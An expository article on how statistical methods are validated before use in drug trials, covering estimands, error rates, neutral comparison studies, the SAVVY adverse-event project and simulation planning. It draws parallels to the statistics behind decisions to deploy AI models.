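# How new statistical methods are validated before use in drug trials, and what this offers AI evaluation

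## What does it mean to validate a statistical method?

Before a new medicine reaches patients, its maker usually has to show in clinical trials that it works, and regulators judge those trials largely by their statistics. A statistical method is the set of rules for drawing a conclusion from a trial: how many patients to enrol, when to look at the results, what to calculate, and what result counts as success. Validating a method means checking, before anyone relies on it, that it performs well enough for its job. This follows the general definition in *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The glossary defines validation as a process to establish that a tool's performance is "acceptable for its intended purpose".

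Validating a statistical method takes more than checking the arithmetic, because a correctly calculated number can still mislead if the method fails in the conditions where it is used. A well-known example is the adaptive trial, in which the sponsor, usually a drug company, plans in advance for a change partway through, such as enrolling more patients if the drug's effect looks smaller than hoped. The ordinary test is sound in a trial of fixed size, but it assumes that the number of patients never depended on the results. In an adaptive trial, early results that make the drug look good by chance keep their full weight because the trial stays small, while extra patients dilute early results that make it look bad by chance. Using the ordinary test there can more than double the chance of declaring an ineffective drug effective, according to FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025),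 a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug rules across regions.

Sometimes a method's validity depends on a single setting. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* describes a standard family of tests for brain scans that controls false positives when researchers judge a region by the height of its peak signal. When they judge it by its extent, the tests produce too many false positives if the threshold for forming a region is low, but not otherwise.

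### One small trial

In a hypothetical trial of a blood-pressure drug, a computer randomly assigns fifty patients to the drug and fifty to a placebo. After twelve weeks, nurses measure how far each patient's blood pressure has fallen. The falls vary a good deal from person to person, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg (millimetres of mercury).

Before trial designers choose a formula, they need to define the quantity it should estimate, called the estimand. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that reflects the trial's clinical question. "How well does the drug work?" is too vague, because some patients will stop taking their tablets. One estimand is the average difference in outcomes between giving everyone the drug and giving everyone the placebo, whether or not they keep taking it. Another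 is the average difference if nobody stopped. The two can have different true values, and a doctor might reasonably want to know either.

An estimator is the rule that turns the data into an estimate of the estimand. The obvious estimator here is the average fall in the drug group minus the average fall in the placebo group. If that difference is 6 mmHg, the estimate is 6 mmHg.

FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) defines bias as a systematic tendency for the estimate to deviate from the true value. Suppose a sponsor wants to know a drug's average effect on blood pressure in everyone assigned to it, whether or not they keep taking it. Four in five patients keep taking it, and their blood pressure falls by 6.25 mmHg more than on placebo. The rest stop and get no benefit, so the true value is 0.8 × 6.25, or 5 mmHg. If nurses measure everyone, the difference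 between the drug and placebo averages will centre on 5 mmHg over many repeated trials. If the clinic loses touch with the patients who stop, and the statistician averages over those who remain, the estimates will centre on 6.25 mmHg, a bias of 1.25 mmHg. Averaging this way assumes that people who stop treatment do about as well as people who continue, which the FDA guideline of 2021 calls often implausible.

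Estimates usually come with an interval to express their uncertainty. In this trial the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from one repetition to the next, is 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 mmHg, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.9 mmHg on either side of the estimate. Coverage is how often such intervals contain the true value over many repetitions, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%. In the version that ignores the patients who stopped, coverage drops to about 91%. With ten times as many patients, it drops to roughly 54%, because the interval is narrower but the bias is unchanged.

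The sponsor also has to decide whether the drug works at all. The usual approach is to start from the null hypothesis that the drug has no effect, and reject it if the data would be surprising enough were it true. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which here means that an ineffective drug passes. The FDA guidance of 2019 gives a one-sided level of 0.025 as typical, at which one in forty ineffective drugs would pass. It also defines the Type I error probability as the maximum across all situations where the null hypothesis holds, so a method that rejects too often in one of them has a high Type I error rate even if its average is low. In the blood-pressure trial, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the difference exceeds about 3.9 mmHg.

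Power is how often the test detects a real effect. If the nurses follow everyone and the true effect is 5 mmHg, the power is about 71%, so nearly three trials in ten would miss a drug that works. Error rates, bias, coverage and power are all operating characteristics, which describe how a design or estimator behaves over many repetitions. For adaptive trials, FDA's 2025 draft adds to this list the expected number of patients and the reliability of decisions made partway through.

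Statisticians cannot learn any of a method's operating characteristics from a single real trial. Boulesteix, Groenwold and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Introduction to statistical simulations in health research*: if one method estimates a difference of 1 and another estimates a difference of 2, an analyst cannot tell which is nearer the truth. Statisticians therefore work out operating characteristics mathematically or by simulation, in which they apply the method to artificial data whose true answer they chose.

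Finally, how well a method performs depends on what it is used for. Regulators of biomarkers, which are biological measurements such as a blood test, use the term "context of use" for a full statement of how a tool is to work and for what purpose. The statement can be very narrow. One example in FDA's *Context of Use* concerns a safety biomarker for acute drug-induced changes to kidney tubules "in male rats". Evidence from male rats would not automatically cover female rats or people. Likewise, a statistical test can be sound for a trial of fixed size but unsound for an adaptive one.

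### AI evaluations and deployment decisions

Developers of AI models make decisions that resemble drug approval in some respects. A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. When a company has trained a new one, its staff or outside testers give it a set of problems, score the responses, and reduce the scores to a figure such as the share of problems solved or dangerous requests refused. This process is an evaluation, and a reusable set of problems with a scoring rule is a benchmark. The company then makes a deployment decision, which is whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or withhold it. An evaluation statistic, meaning the figure together with the rule that produces it and its stated uncertainty, informs that decision. A hundred test requests stand in for the millions that users will send,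 much as a hundred patients in a trial stand in for everyone with high blood pressure.

Published AI research often does not report uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended. Because the review covered published benchmarks, it does not show how carefully any particular company made a release decision. But the figures suggest that an AI developer cannot assume the field's usual statistical practices are good enough.

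### Four things to check

Someone who asks whether a result is valid may be asking whether the test measures the intended property, whether the estimator recovers the estimand, whether the software computes the estimator correctly, or whether the decision rule makes acceptable errors. These questions need separate answers, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to any other.

**Does the test measure the intended property?** Psychologists call this construct validity. A construct is something, like intelligence, that can't be measured directly the way height can. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which was poor in the language models of the time. A tester could draw AIME questions at random,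 average the results and report an interval with exactly 95% coverage, but this would be an excellent estimate only of performance on AIME questions. More questions of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without making it a better measure of arithmetic in general.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two criteria from the 1950s to test for this. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). These criteria help, but benchmarks that all came from calculator-free exams could correlate well and still share the same flaw.

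In medicine, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group makes a similar distinction between analytical validation, which covers an instrument's technical performance, and clinical validation, which covers whether it captures the concept of interest. A blood-pressure cuff can give exact readings, but if the doctor is interested in strokes, blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that takes the place of the outcome that matters.

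**Does the estimator recover the estimand?** Suppose the nurses have a perfect cuff and blood pressure is exactly what the sponsor cares about. The trial compares three doses with placebo, with fifty patients in each group, and reports only the dose with the largest fall. If all three doses truly lower blood pressure by 5 mmHg, the reported effect will average about 6.2, because the winning dose tends to be the one whose patients did best by chance. FDA's 2025 draft warns about this overestimation when a sponsor selects a treatment at an interim analysis. A developer who tests several versions of a model and reports the best score, without a fresh test, will tend to overestimate that version's performance for the same reason.

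Validating a statistical method includes checking that the software computes the estimator correctly. According to the FDA edition of the ICH's 1998 guideline on trial statistics, the credibility of the results depends on the quality of both the methods and the software. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming for clinical trials* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of programming errors, such as including the wrong patients or miscalculating a quality-of-life score from the individual questions. Of the 31 British trials units that answered the paper's survey, 24 used independent programming, in which a second person writes the analysis separately and compares the output.

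This is a strong check on the code, but it can't catch mistakes in the plan. If the plan for the blood-pressure trial ignores patients who stopped, two careful programmers will get the same result, and it will be wrong for the chosen estimand. In the survey, nearly all the units (97%) routinely validated the programs for final analyses, but only 57% did so for interim analyses, even though the choices in an adaptive trial are made at those analyses.

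**Does the decision rule have acceptable error rates?** Suppose a sponsor is choosing between two doses partway through a trial. The higher dose truly lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg and the lower dose by 3, and the sponsor will keep whichever has produced the larger average fall so far. Even if the blood pressure cuff is accurate, the code is correct, and the difference in averages is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the doses, this rule discards the better dose about a third of the time with ten patients on each dose, and about one time in six with fifty. FDA asks sponsors to calculate the probability of selecting the better dose because early data may be too noisy to support the choice.

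Release rules for AI models can fail in the same way. A hypothetical rule might clear a model if it complies with fewer than five of a hundred dangerous test requests. A model whose true compliance rate is 8% would pass about one time in eleven. No estimator can determine whether that is acceptable, because it is a judgement that depends on how much harm those requests could do.

### The question for AI, and the label "validation gate"

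Drug companies and regulators have long experience of checking estimators and decision rules before using them in drug trials. Which checks should an AI evaluation statistic pass before anyone uses it to make a deployment decision? And how much of the pharmaceutical practice still works when nobody knows the true risk the statistic is meant to estimate?

A "validation gate" here means a check that a method must pass before a decision may rest on it. The term is descriptive, not regulatory, and no single office runs such a gate for drug trials. Devenport, Mielke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for drug companies, insist in *Statistical Methodology Groups in the Pharmaceutical Industry* that statistical innovations "must be rigorously validated". The work they describe is divided among methodology groups (the company teams that develop and test new methods), reviewers for scientific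 journals, and joint projects with academics and regulators. FDA expects the sponsor of an adaptive trial to justify the design and compare its operating characteristics with those of the alternatives, but its guidance is only a set of recommendations, and sponsors may propose another approach. A method supported by a good paper can therefore still meet objections when a company wants to use it in a particular trial.

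## How does a new method reach routine use in a drug company?

Devenport and colleagues wrote their account of methodology groups on behalf of the Statistical Methodology Leaders group of the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry. The leaders in this group come from more than 25 mid-size and large drug companies and contract research organisations (firms that run trials for other companies).

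A drug company's methodology group does both research and consultancy. It looks for problems that recur across trials, develops and tests possible solutions, and supplies the software, templates and training that other statisticians need to apply them. It also advises project teams on trial designs and replies to regulators. Devenport and colleagues describe a cycle that starts with open-ended exploration, during which the company has to tolerate failure. The group then sets priorities and expected results, and the cycle ends when people outside the group can use the method.

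Testing a new method takes time that project statisticians rarely have. They work to trial deadlines and may never test a fix beyond the trial that prompted it. But some problems persist from one project to the next. In cancer trials, for example, the standard way to compare survival between two groups is the log-rank test, which has the most power when a drug's benefit stays constant over time. Immunotherapies often take months to start working, so the test can miss a real benefit, and methodologists from several companies have promoted alternatives.

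Methodologists may also sit on a company's governance and advisory boards, where they can comment on a design before it is final. Devenport and colleagues want them there, but not as a "policeman". They also want methods to be peer reviewed, preferably in papers written with academics and regulators, because a solution from several organisations is more credible than one from a single company. They call for rigorous validation but set out no formal pass-or-fail step, so a new method advances by persuading people. They name no error rate that a method must meet, no minimum set of simulations, and nobody with the power to reject one.

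The authors, who lead methodology groups themselves, argue for such groups by giving examples of their benefit, such as the wide uptake of covariate adjustment, which makes a trial's estimate more precise by accounting for patients' characteristics at the start. They concede that the benefit is hard to express in standard business measures, and they don't compare companies that have a methodology group with companies that don't. They also acknowledge that groupthink could lead like-minded experts to reject a good idea, and recommend hiring people of varied backgrounds and seniority to prevent this.

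### Four phases of evidence

If no approval step exists for new methods, a statistician needs another way to judge how far to trust one. *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale of four phases, modelled on those of drug development. One of its two examples is Firth's correction, which solves a problem with rare events. Suppose 5 of 50 patients on a drug have a certain side effect and none of 50 on placebo do. Statisticians would normally estimate the odds ratio (the odds of the side effect on the drug divided by the odds on placebo) by fitting a model by maximum likelihood, but that gives no finite answer here because the odds on placebo are zero. In this simple case, Firth's correction amounts to adding half a patient to each of the four counts, which gives an odds ratio of about 12.

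In phase I, a researcher introduces an idea and argues from theory that it is sound, with proofs and perhaps a toy example. David Firth did this in 1993, when he derived his correction algebraically as a way to reduce bias. Phase II adds the first simulations, in a narrow range of settings, and some simple analyses of real data. Heinze and Schemper supplied this evidence for Firth's correction in 2002. After phase II, an analyst may use the method with caution in some applied settings.

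In phase III, researchers test the method against its competitors in a wide range of settings to find out which of its assumptions matter. Ideally, these researchers have no stake in the result. For Firth's correction, van Smeden and colleagues, none of whom had published on it before, ran 465 simulation scenarios in 2016. In phase IV, researchers review how people have used the method and look for conditions in which it fails, so that by the end statisticians know when to prefer it and when to avoid it. In 2018 Mansournia and colleagues summarised the evidence on Firth's correction and its competitors, explained why they give different answers, and advised analysts on how to detect the underlying problem.

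The other example is predictive mean matching, which fills in a missing value by copying the recorded value of a "donor", someone for whom a model predicts a similar value. Little proposed it in 1988 without proving that it was valid. Three years later, Heitjan and Little used it to fill in missing seatbelt and blood-alcohol records for fatal road accidents, and their small simulation gave promising but imperfect results. Schenker and Taylor compared several ways of choosing donors in 1996. In 2014, Morris, White and Royston tested the method in conditions where they expected it to perform poorly, such as small samples.

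Each of these successful methods took about 25 years to pass through all four phases. Heinze and colleagues chose them from their own areas of research because published studies still rarely cover every phase. In a pilot study, they classified the papers in one volume of each of four biostatistics journals by phase. Phase I papers dominated in one journal and phase II papers in the other three, and phase IV papers were scarce. Only one person rated each journal, so the pattern is tentative.

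Heinze and colleagues blame incentives when testing of a new method stops at an early phase. Funders prefer to pay for new ideas, many journals favour new methods over comparisons of existing ones, and young researchers need "original" work to get a permanent job. A careful test of someone else's method can look like just another simulation study. In drug development, regulators make sure that a candidate drug goes through the phases. Heinze and colleagues do not envisage a single body doing the same for statistical methods, so users can check on their scale how much evidence exists for a method, but nothing in the scale stops anyone from using a phase II method in a trial.

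### Who does the comparing

Most published evaluations of statistical methods come from the methods' inventors. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) examined 115 articles that tested methods on simulated or real data, drawn from two biostatistics journals. Of these, 106 evaluated a method proposed in the same article, and nine evaluated only existing methods.

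Researchers rarely report that their own new method performs poorly. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, surveyed 55 articles that compared methods for sorting cases into categories, such as patients with and without a disease. None of the 43 articles that introduced a new method found it worse than the existing ones. Of the 12 that compared only existing methods, five found no clear winner. The paper calls for more neutral comparison studies, in which the comparison is the main purpose of the article, the researchers have no strong attachment to any of the methods, and they choose the methods, datasets and criteria rationally.

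New methods ought to be better than old ones on average, so a run of favourable results does not prove bias. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, therefore followed the same pairs of methods from one paper to the next. The methods prepared data from a device that measures chemical marks on DNA. In the papers that introduced a method, it beat the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (95%). In later neutral papers, by researchers who had invented neither method, the newer one won 64% of 77 comparisons. The field was therefore making progress, but much less than the inventors' results suggested. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral, which may have exaggerated the gap.

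The gap can arise without dishonesty. An inventor will hunt for a bug when the new method does badly but may accept a bad result from a competing method. Inventors also tend to refine a method on the same datasets that they later use to demonstrate it. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which four methods for analysing genetic data were each tested under the study design that a rival's inventors had used. Three of the four did worse than in their own papers. One had ranked first in 13 of 15 settings in its own paper but came last in 17 of 24 under the rival's design. Changing the datasets had the largest effect. The inventors of the fourth method, which did not do worse, had borrowed their study design from an earlier comparison. Four methods are too few to generalise from, and Nießl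 and colleagues may have lacked the inventors' skill in using them.

Simulations give a method's inventor even more freedom, because they are easy to rerun. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) modified a standard prediction method and did not expect the new version to do better. When they followed a simulation plan written in advance, the two methods performed almost identically. They then made their method look good in ways that a reader of the final version alone could not have detected. They changed the artificial data until their method beat a simpler competitor in some conditions, dropped the standard method from the comparison, and reported only a favourable selection of the results.

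Neutral researchers face many of the same choices. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed a neutral comparison of 13 methods for predicting survival on 18 cancer datasets. They varied which datasets to include, how to score the predictions, how to handle failed runs and how to average the results, which gave 288 defensible combinations. Twelve of the 13 methods came first or second in at least one combination. The other method, which ignored all information about the individual patient, ranked third at best.

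A protocol written before the study limits this freedom, as it does in a clinical trial, and Lange and colleagues recommend one for any study that claims to confirm how a method performs. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) goes further, proposing that researchers pool existing methods and simulation designs in a shared benchmark, then introduce new methods separately from new simulations. Inventors would then have to test their methods on simulations that other people had designed.

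Most of these experiments concern genetics and prediction rather than the analysis of drug trials, so their percentages may not apply to drug trials. The mechanisms plausibly still apply, because a methodology group that invents a method, runs the simulations and promotes the result inside its own company is in the same position as the inventors in these surveys.

### One project's missing data

Devenport and colleagues give the software package rbmi (reference-based multiple imputation) as an example of a method that spread. It addresses the common problem of patients dropping out of a trial before all their repeated measurements have been taken. In multiple imputation, a statistician fills in each missing measurement several times with plausible values drawn from a model, analyses each completed dataset, and combines the results so that the final uncertainty includes the uncertainty about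 the missing measurements.

Whether an assumption about missing data is plausible depends on what happens to people after they stop treatment. Suppose that blood pressure falls by an average of 6 mmHg at week 4 and 10 mmHg at week 12 on a drug, and by 2 and 5 mmHg on placebo. A patient with the average fall on the drug at week 4 then stops taking it and never returns to the clinic. If the statistician assumes that the patient continued like the rest of the drug group, the expected fall at week 12 is 10 mmHg. Reference-based methods use the placebo group's results to estimate it instead. *Multiple imputation of partially observed data after treatment-withdrawal* (2023) describes two of these methods. Under "jump to reference", the patient is expected to match the placebo average after stopping, which gives 5 mmHg. Under "copy increment from reference", the patient keeps the 4 mmHg advantage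 over placebo gained by week 4, which gives 9 mmHg.

In the earlier example, averaging over only the patients who remained overstated the drug's effect. Jump to reference would correct the estimate to the true 5 mmHg, because the patients who stopped treatment lost all benefit, as the method assumes. If they had kept some benefit, the method would underestimate the effect. Simulations can show that the method works when its assumption holds, but someone who knows the drug has to judge whether the assumption is reasonable.

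According to Devenport and colleagues, the methodologists had enough time to evaluate the approach thoroughly, build software and publish, whereas a rushed team might have settled for a one-off fix. One of the resulting papers, *Standard and reference-based conditional mean imputation* (2021), presents a variant without random draws, so two analysts with the same data will get exactly the same answer. The statistician fills in each missing value once, with its expected value, and then calculates the standard error with the jackknife, which repeats the whole analysis leaving out one patient at a time. The developers published their simulation code and released rbmi as a free package for the statistical programming language R. Anyone can rerun their tests, although the developers designed those tests themselves.

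### Checking the software

Most of the trials units surveyed by Gamble and colleagues used independent programming, but this catches fewer errors when both programmers use the same package, because they will both reproduce any error in it. Someone also has to test the package itself, for instance by running it on artificial data with a known answer or comparing its results with those of a separately written program.

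Heinze and colleagues suggest that a method's software should improve as evidence about the method accumulates. By the end of phase II, early adopters should have an open version to try. By the end of phase III, the software should be reasonably fast and easy to use, and by phase IV people should understand the method well enough to program it independently in several packages. Devenport and colleagues say that open packages let companies share the work of validation and maintenance, and some companies now employ software engineers in their methodology groups.

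Open code exposes mistakes. When Nießl and colleagues reran the programs behind the four genetic methods they studied, they found that one team had miscalculated its main accuracy score. The error had favored the competing methods, so correcting it made the new method look better. But their search for those four papers showed that such checks are seldom possible, because most of the papers they considered had no published, working code that reproduced the results.

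### Seventeen trials and one old estimator

In the SAVVY project, nine drug companies and three academic institutions tested how well the estimators that companies already routinely used measure the risk of an adverse event. An adverse event is any unfavourable sign, symptom or illness that appears during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it.

The difficulty is that trials don't follow every patient for the same length of time, and some patients die before they could have had the event. Suppose that 100 patients start a drug. In the first six months, 10 have a particular adverse event, and later in that period 40 others die without it. Of the 50 who remain, 25 joined too recently to have been followed any further. Among the other 25, five have the event in the next six months. Three ways of estimating the one-year risk give three answers:

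| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence proportion | 15 observed events ÷ 100 patients | 15% |
| One minus Kaplan-Meier | 1 − (90/100 × 20/25) | 28% |
| Aalen-Johansen | 10/100 + (50/100 × 5/25) | 20% |

The incidence proportion is too low because it counts the 25 recent arrivals as if they had completed the year without the event. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is too high because it treats the 40 patients who died as if they could still have had the event later. The Aalen-Johansen estimator, which dates from 1978, corrects both errors. For the second six months, it multiplies the half of patients who reach that period alive and without the event by the fifth of those followed who then have it.

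To find out how much this matters in practice, the academics wrote programs for each estimator and sent them to the companies. Each company ran the programs on trials it chose and returned only summary results, so no patient data left the company. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2021) combined the results from 17 trials and 186 types of adverse event, following an analysis plan the project had published. On average, one minus Kaplan-Meier gave a risk about 1.2 times the Aalen-Johansen figure, and the incidence proportion differed from that figure by less than 5%.

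Some errors were much larger than the averages. In a summary with the same main title, Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) report that Kaplan-Meier overstated the risk by up to a factor of five and that the incidence proportion understated it by up to a factor of three. European product information describes a side effect as "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of patients and "very common" above that. Kaplan-Meier moved 14 of 86 common events into the higher category. The errors also don't reliably cancel when a company compares a drug with a control. The incidence proportion got the ratio of the two risks about right on average but overstated it by up to a factor of three, while Kaplan-Meier understated it by up to a factor of four.

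"Too high" and "too low" here mean relative to the Aalen-Johansen estimate, because nobody knows the true risks in a real trial. This comparison therefore could not reveal errors in the Aalen-Johansen estimator itself. The case for that estimator comes from mathematical theory and from an earlier simulation study by the same project, in which the researchers set the true risks themselves and found a similar pattern. The real trials added evidence that the conditions that cause large errors occur in practice. How often they occur is less certain, since the companies chose the trials and 12 of the 17 were in cancer, where deaths are frequent.

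The project released its methods as a free R package, savvyr. Rufibach and colleagues found that routine safety reports still overwhelmingly used the incidence proportion, although the Aalen-Johansen estimator had been published four and a half decades earlier and had theory, simulations, real-trial evidence and free software behind it. They also looked at six guidelines on reporting harms, including documents from FDA and ICH, and none mentioned the problem of patients who die or leave the trial for related reasons before an adverse event can happen.

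## How does simulation test a trial design or an estimator?

The SAVVY researchers needed simulations to compare their estimators with the true values. In any simulation study, a statistician applies a method to thousands of artificial datasets with a known answer and records how often the method is wrong and by how much.

Simulation isn't always necessary. In a trial of fixed size, formulas usually give the error rates. According to FDA's 2019 guidance, theory also provides them for traditional group sequential designs, in which the sponsor plans one or more early looks at the results and may stop the trial at any of them. But designs that adapt several features at once often have no usable formula. Boulesteix and colleagues also point out that most theoretical results hold only under specific assumptions about the data, which can be unrealistic in complex problems.

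Statisticians have two published schemes for planning simulation studies. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) presents ADEMP, which stands for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. It is mainly for people who evaluate ways of analysing data. *Clinical Trial Simulation* (Lee, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2026) presents OCTAVE, which is for people planning a complicated trial and stands for objectives, characteristics of underlying factors, trial designs, analysis methods, valuation and evidence. OCTAVE separates what the designers choose, such as the number of early looks at the data, from the "underlying factors" they can't control, such as how much patients vary.

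### The question and the artificial patients

Suppose the sponsor of the blood-pressure trial, with 50 patients on the drug and 50 on placebo, wants to look at the results halfway. If the drug is clearly working after 25 patients in each group, the trial will stop. Otherwise it will continue to the full 100. The sponsor wants to know whether looking twice would make an ineffective drug more likely to pass, and how much the option to stop early would reduce the number of patients needed. FDA's 2025 draft asks for specific objectives like these that are tied to a decision.

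Next, the statistician writes the rules for generating artificial patients' data, which Morris and colleagues call the data-generating mechanism. For each placebo patient, the computer might draw a fall in blood pressure from a bell curve with an average of 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of 10. For each patient on the drug, it draws from the same curve shifted by the drug's true effect, which is zero if the drug is ineffective. FDA accepts that a simple model is often appropriate, but a statistician may need a more complex one, such as a model of each patient's progress over time fitted to data from earlier trials.

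Another approach is to draw patients at random, with replacement, from a real dataset. This keeps the quirks of real data but usually explores only one situation. If the patients on the drug happened to do 2 mmHg better in the original trial, then 2 mmHg is the true effect in every resampled trial, even if the drug does nothing. A statistician who treated the resampled trials as trials of an ineffective drug would therefore get the wrong Type I error rate.

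The statistician also has to state the estimand, the quantity a method is meant to estimate, because two methods can correctly estimate different quantities. In a trial with a yes-or-no outcome, the odds ratio for patients who share the same characteristics generally differs from the odds ratio for the whole population. If one method estimates the first and another the second, a simulation that compares both with the same true value will make at least one look biased. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of a leading medical statistics journal. Of the 64 studies that evaluated estimates, 13 did not state the estimand.

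### Choosing the scenarios

Each scenario combines a true effect with values for everything else that could change the results, such as the standard deviation. Statisticians call these other values nuisance parameters because they are not what the trial is about. Suppose the sponsor expects a standard deviation of 10 mmHg and declares success whenever the drug beats placebo by at least 3.9 mmHg. In a single-look trial, the Type I error rate would be 2.5% if the sponsor were right, but about 5% if the standard deviation were really 12 mmHg. The usual test largely avoids this problem by estimating the standard deviation from the trial's own data, but in a complex design, statisticians may not know in advance which nuisance parameters matter.

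FDA's 2019 guidance gives the example of a trial that compares deaths over two years in a cancer that kills half of patients within about six months. If the drug is ineffective, the death rate is the same in both groups, but that rate could be 5%, 50% or 99%, and the Type I error rate might differ each time. Medical experts might rule out death rates below 75%. The statistician could then simulate trials with death rates of 75%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and argue that the Type I error rate is also acceptable between those values. If half the placebo patients in the real trial died, the sponsor would have to run more simulations, because 50% is outside the simulated range.

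In its 2025 draft, FDA acknowledges that no simulation grid can cover every combination of nuisance parameters consistent with an ineffective drug, "even in the simplest trial designs". It treats this gap as extra uncertainty and expects additional justification for a design whose Type I error rate can only be understood through simulation. The sponsor also has to give clinical reasons for the range of parameter values it simulated and show that the steps between them are small enough.

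Published simulations often use settings that aren't based on real data. In the review by Morris and colleagues, 97 of the 100 studies generated data from a model, and 69 of those 97 took no parameter values from real data. The most careful study based its settings on 14,886 published meta-analyses.

The number of scenarios grows quickly. Four possible effects, four standard deviations, four dropout rates and four recruitment speeds make 256 combinations. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with the most important scenarios, such as an ineffective drug, and adding others based on the results. Varying one factor at a time requires fewer simulations, but it can miss problems that appear only when two factors are extreme together. Morris and colleagues suggest using the existing results to predict the results of an untried combination, then simulating it to check the prediction. If the prediction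 is wrong, the statistician needs to explore further.

### Four ways to run one trial

FDA asks sponsors to include a benchmark, a design whose behaviour statisticians already understand well. For the blood-pressure trial, the obvious benchmark is a single look at the end. The table compares it with three ways of looking twice. In all three, the trial succeeds if the drug's advantage exceeds the threshold at either look. The last three columns assume that the drug truly lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg. This case is simple enough to calculate without simulation if the standard deviation is known to be 10, so a correct simulation should reproduce the figures.

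| Rule | Halfway threshold (mmHg) | Final threshold (mmHg) | Type I error rate | Power | Average number of patients | Average estimate (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look | none | 3.9 | 2.5% | 71% | 100 | 5.0 |
| Two looks, uncorrected | 5.5 | 3.9 | 4.2% | 73% | 79 | 5.6 |
| Two looks, Pocock | 6.2 | 4.4 | 2.5% | 66% | 83 | 5.5 |
| Two looks, O'Brien-Fleming | 7.9 | 4.0 | 2.5% | 70% | 92 | 5.3 |

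The uncorrected rule applies the usual one-sided level of 0.025 at each look, so an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing the halfway test and a 2.5% chance of passing the final one. Its chance of passing at least one is 4.2% rather than 5%, because the same fifty patients count in both tests and some lucky trials would pass both. This is still far above the intended 2.5%.

The other two rules restore the rate by making each test harder to pass. Pocock's rule uses the same stricter level, about 0.015, at both looks. The O'Brien-Fleming rule uses a much stricter level halfway, about 0.003, so the level at the end can be 0.024, almost the usual one.

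When the drug works, Pocock's rule needs 17 fewer patients on average but loses about five percentage points of power, while the O'Brien-Fleming rule needs eight fewer and loses almost no power. The O'Brien-Fleming saving grows with the trial's power, and FDA's 2019 guidance gives a figure of roughly 15% for a trial with 90% power. The uncorrected rule has the highest power and needs the fewest patients of the four, but only because it lets more ineffective drugs through. A report that left out the Type I error rate would make it look like the best rule.

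Correcting the threshold still leaves the estimate biased, because a trial that stops on a lucky early result has no later patients to offset it. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the estimated effect averages 5.3 mmHg over all trials, slightly above the true 5. Among the roughly 15% of trials that stop halfway, it averages 9.4 mmHg, nearly double the true value. A doctor reading about a trial that stopped early would care more about the second figure. For trials that select a treatment or a subgroup partway through, Morris and colleagues similarly consider it stricter, and arguably more appropriate, to report the bias for each possible selection than to average over all of them.

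### Choosing what to measure

FDA's general list of performance measures for adaptive designs includes most of those in the table, along with the expected length of the trial, the coverage of confidence intervals and the mean squared error. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, so both bias and random variation increase it. FDA also suggests looking at more than averages. In this example, the average is 92 patients, but every trial has either 50 or 100.

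A single summary of performance can hide why or when a method does badly. Morris and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two estimators, one unbiased and the other biased but more precise. The biased estimator has the smaller mean squared error in trials with fewer than 60 patients and the larger error in trials with more than 60, because adding patients reduces random variation but not this bias. In a simulation of only one trial size, either estimator could look better, depending on the size chosen.

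Coverage has a similar problem. An interval can miss the truth because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. To tell the two apart, Morris and colleagues propose checking how often the intervals contain the method's own average estimate. In the earlier trial, where the analysis ignored patients who stopped treatment, the intervals contained the true 5 mmHg too rarely, but they would contain the method's average of 6.25 mmHg about 95% of the time. The intervals' width is right, so the statistician should look for a source of bias.

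The "valuation" step in OCTAVE also covers burdens that error rates don't measure, such as the staff hours a design needs per patient or the extra months regulators may take to review an unfamiliar design. Lee and colleagues recommend quantifying these burdens where possible. In the blood-pressure trial, saving eight patients might not justify the halfway analysis.

### How many repetitions?

A simulation gives slightly different results each time someone runs it with different random numbers. The Monte Carlo standard error measures how much. For a proportion such as the Type I error rate, it is

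√(p(1 − p)/R),

where p is the proportion and R is the number of repetitions. At p = 0.025, it is about 0.005 with 1,000 repetitions and 0.0005 with 100,000.

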